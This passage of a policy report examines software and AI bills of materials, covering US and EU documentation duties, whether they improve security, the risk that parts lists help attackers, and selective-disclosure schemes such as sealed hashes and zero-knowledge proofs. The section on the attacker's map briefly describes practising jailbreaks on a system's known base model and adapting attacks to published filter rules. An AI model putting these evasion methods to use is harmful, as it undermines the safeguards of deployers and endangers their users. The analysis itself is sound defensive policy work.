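Some US rules for particular industries remain binding. According to Morgan Lewis, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to include an SBOM in their applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since March 2023, and the FDA may refuse an application with an inadequate SBOM. For connected vehicles, the Commerce Department proposed that companies file an SBOM or a hardware list every year, but dropped the idea after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Companies now certify that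 they have checked their supply chains, and keep supporting documents, which may include an SBOM, in case the department requests them.

| Documents | When the rule applies | Who receives them | Must they be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | National authorities and notified bodies | No |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies that build on the model | No |
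| AI Act: training-data summary | Same dates | Everyone | Yes |
| CRA: SBOM | From 11 December 2027 | Regulators on request; users if the manufacturer agrees | No |
| CRA: reports of exploited flaws | Since 11 September 2026 | National response teams and ENISA; affected users get a warning | No |
| US government software: SBOM | Optional since 23 January 2026 | An agency whose contract asks for it | No |
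| US medical devices: SBOM | Since March 2023 | FDA | No |
| US connected vehicles: supply-chain records | Since 17 March 2025 | Commerce Department on request | No |

Only the training-data summary has to be public. Most of these laws are designed to help regulators inspect companies, not to let customers search for vulnerable parts.

### Whether documentation duties improve security

A documentation duty could lead companies to produce more SBOMs without making anyone safer. To show a security benefit, researchers would need to find that companies under the duty fix flaws sooner or suffer fewer successful attacks than similar companies not subject to it.

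OMB called the US process unproven, but its memorandum gives no data on whether the process worked. OMB may be right, since a signed promise to develop software securely is hard to verify. But it doesn't say whether the process failed or nobody measured it properly.

The Cyber Safety Review Board heard of no one who had used an SBOM to find copies of Log4j vulnerable to Log4Shell. But most suppliers had no duty to produce an SBOM at the time, so this is evidence about early SBOMs, not about SBOMs under a mature mandate. The tiny share of open-source projects that publish an SBOM is similarly weak evidence about a mandate, since most open-source projects had no obligation to publish one.

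The CRA's reporting duty is less than three months old. The Commission has to assess the reporting platform by 11 September 2028 and the whole act by 11 December 2030. Until then, companies' awareness of the act is one early indicator of its effect. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with the act, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells vulnerability-management products and benefits when companies worry about the act, but it didn't conduct the survey.

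The FDA's rule might allow a better test because it has a clear starting date. Researchers could compare how quickly manufacturers fixed flaws in devices approved shortly before and after March 2023, and use similar products outside the rule to account for general trends. The same law introduced other security duties, such as plans for handling newly discovered flaws, so even a clear improvement wouldn't prove that SBOMs caused it. Comparing manufacturers that have detailed SBOMs with those that have minimal ones could help separate the effects, though careful companies would probably write more detailed SBOMs and also fix flaws faster.

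### The attacker's map

The companies that objected to filing vehicle SBOMs worried that a list of parts could also help attackers. A list of an AI system's parts could save attackers work in several ways.

An attacker who knows which component versions a system uses can work out which known flaws to try. Suppose an attacker has collected the SBOMs of a thousand companies. When an advisory for parse-kit appears, the attacker can search them with a program and have a list of targets within seconds, before many of the companies have read the advisory. Without the SBOMs, the attacker would have to probe each system, and those attempts might show up in its logs and warn the defender before the attack.

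Knowing a model's lineage helps attackers in a similar way. An attacker who knows that the retailer's assistant comes from base-7b can download that model and practise jailbreaks on it without the retailer having any record of the attempts. Tan and colleagues found that many jailbreaks prepared this way survive fine-tuning.

Filter designs may help attackers most, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. If the retailer published a rule that flags messages longer than 2,000 characters, an attacker would keep messages under that limit.

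Defenders of disclosure can answer parts of this argument well by pointing out that attackers often learn the same facts anyway or manage without them. Attackers scanning for Log4Shell didn't need an SBOM, because they could send the same malicious text to every server on the internet and see which ones responded. An attacker who doesn't know which base model a system was built on could try jailbreaks prepared for each of a few dozen popular ones, and even jailbreaks prepared on an unrelated model often work.

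Secrecy is also a fragile defence. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key, because a stolen key is much easier to replace than a whole design. Former employees, suppliers and contractors may know which base model the retailer uses, and replacing that model would take much longer than changing a leaked password.

Another reply is that defenders gain more from a full list than attackers do. A defender has to find every vulnerable copy, and a list that covers 90 per cent of the components may miss a vulnerable one, whereas an attacker needs only one way in and may find a partial list almost as useful as a complete one. This is a good argument for making complete lists and giving them to people who will use them, but a weaker one for publishing them. If few customers search an SBOM and many attackers do, publication could help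 the attackers more.

The objection is weak for software that anyone can download, since an attacker can scan it and make a list. It is much stronger in these cases:

- A flaw is public but the company can't fix it yet. The retailer was in this position while it waited for a new version of web-kit, and makers of cars and medical devices may be in it for months.
- The system is closed to outsiders. An attacker who can't probe an internal fraud detector would learn a lot from its parts list.
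- A defence depends on details that are easy to avoid once known, such as filter thresholds or the exact prompts in a security test.
- One database holds the lists of many companies, so a single theft exposes them all.

EU law makes some allowance for the objection when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The national team that receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts in other affected countries, but may delay doing so on security grounds. The European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays on 11 December 2025. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information. Manufacturers may also delay publishing details of a fixed flaw until users have had a chance to install the fix.

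Suppliers may also misuse the security objection to hide an old library they don't want to replace, or a dataset they had no right to use. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025), trade-secret claims will make the AI Act harder to enforce. A company that refuses to show a record even to a regulator that must keep it confidential should have to explain what attack it fears.

### Showing the records to some people

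The simplest compromise is to decide access by role. If the retailer sold its assistant to other shops, it could divide the records like this:

| Information | Public | Shops that buy the assistant | Auditors and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's version and hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names and versions of components | No | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement | Yes |
| Training-data sources | Summary | Summary | Full index |
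| Filter rules and test prompts | No | Test results only | Yes |
| Conversation logs | No | Their own | A sample, with personal details removed where possible |

The buyers need component names because they may have to shut down the assistant during an attack before the retailer contacts them. They don't need the filter rules for that. However, a confidentiality agreement doesn't stop a buyer's employee from leaking the list, and an attacker could pose as a buyer. A "restricted" list shared with thousands of customers is close to public, so the retailer should plan as if attackers have it.

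A redacted list leaves out some entries or hides their names. Marking a hidden entry "withheld" lets readers know it exists, but they can't search for it when a flaw appears. The retailer could give readers a sealed version of the entry instead:

```
seal = H(random number, "parse-kit 1.0.8")
```

H is a hash function, and the retailer keeps the random number secret. If buyers later ask about parse-kit, the retailer reveals the number and the name, and the buyers compute the seal again to confirm that the entry was there from the start. Without the random number, an attacker could quickly hash the name and version of every public package on an ordinary laptop and look for matches. The retailer can prove that a component is on the list by opening its seal, but must open every seal to prove that a component is absent.

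Confidential filing gives a regulator the complete list. The CRA requires regulators to protect trade secrets and source code, and Article 78 of the AI Act contains a similar duty. The CRA also allows regulators to collect SBOMs for a whole category of products and share anonymised totals, which could show, for example, that hundreds of products depend on one library with a single volunteer maintainer.

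Filing is less useful to customers during an attack, because they still don't have the list. They depend on the manufacturer to search it and warn them, as the CRA requires, or on the authorities, which may warn users if the manufacturer fails to do so in time. Requesting lists only when needed, as EU regulators and the Commerce Department do, avoids creating a large database that attackers could steal, but it also prevents regulators from searching everyone's lists in the first hours after a flaw becomes public. For ordinary software, letting manufacturers keep the lists seems better, provided regulators occasionally test whether manufacturers can produce an accurate one within a day.

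Some cryptographic proofs reveal a property of a list without revealing the list. With a zero-knowledge proof, the retailer could show that no vulnerable version of parse-kit is on its AIBOM, while hiding everything else on it. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The retailer publishes a single sealed value for the whole list, and an auditor who has inspected the list signs that value.
2. When a flaw appears, the retailer's software turns the statement "no entry is parse-kit 1.0.3 to 1.0.12" into a set of equations, with the list as the secret input.
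3. The software produces a proof that someone with the list behind the sealed value has solved the equations.
4. The buyer's software checks the proof. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing.

Checking a few hundred entries takes much less computation than proving how someone trained a model. Hardware-backed attestations can be faster for buyers who trust the chip maker.

Proofs can also leak information through repeated requests. If a buyer requests a proof for each of 10,000 known flaws and the retailer can't provide three of them, the buyer has learned where to attack. The retailer could limit requests to newly published flaws and take a few days to install a fix before answering, but this would leave honest buyers uncertain in the meantime.

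The auditor's signature in the first step is as important as the mathematics, because without it the retailer could leave parse-kit off the list and then produce a valid proof that the list doesn't contain it.
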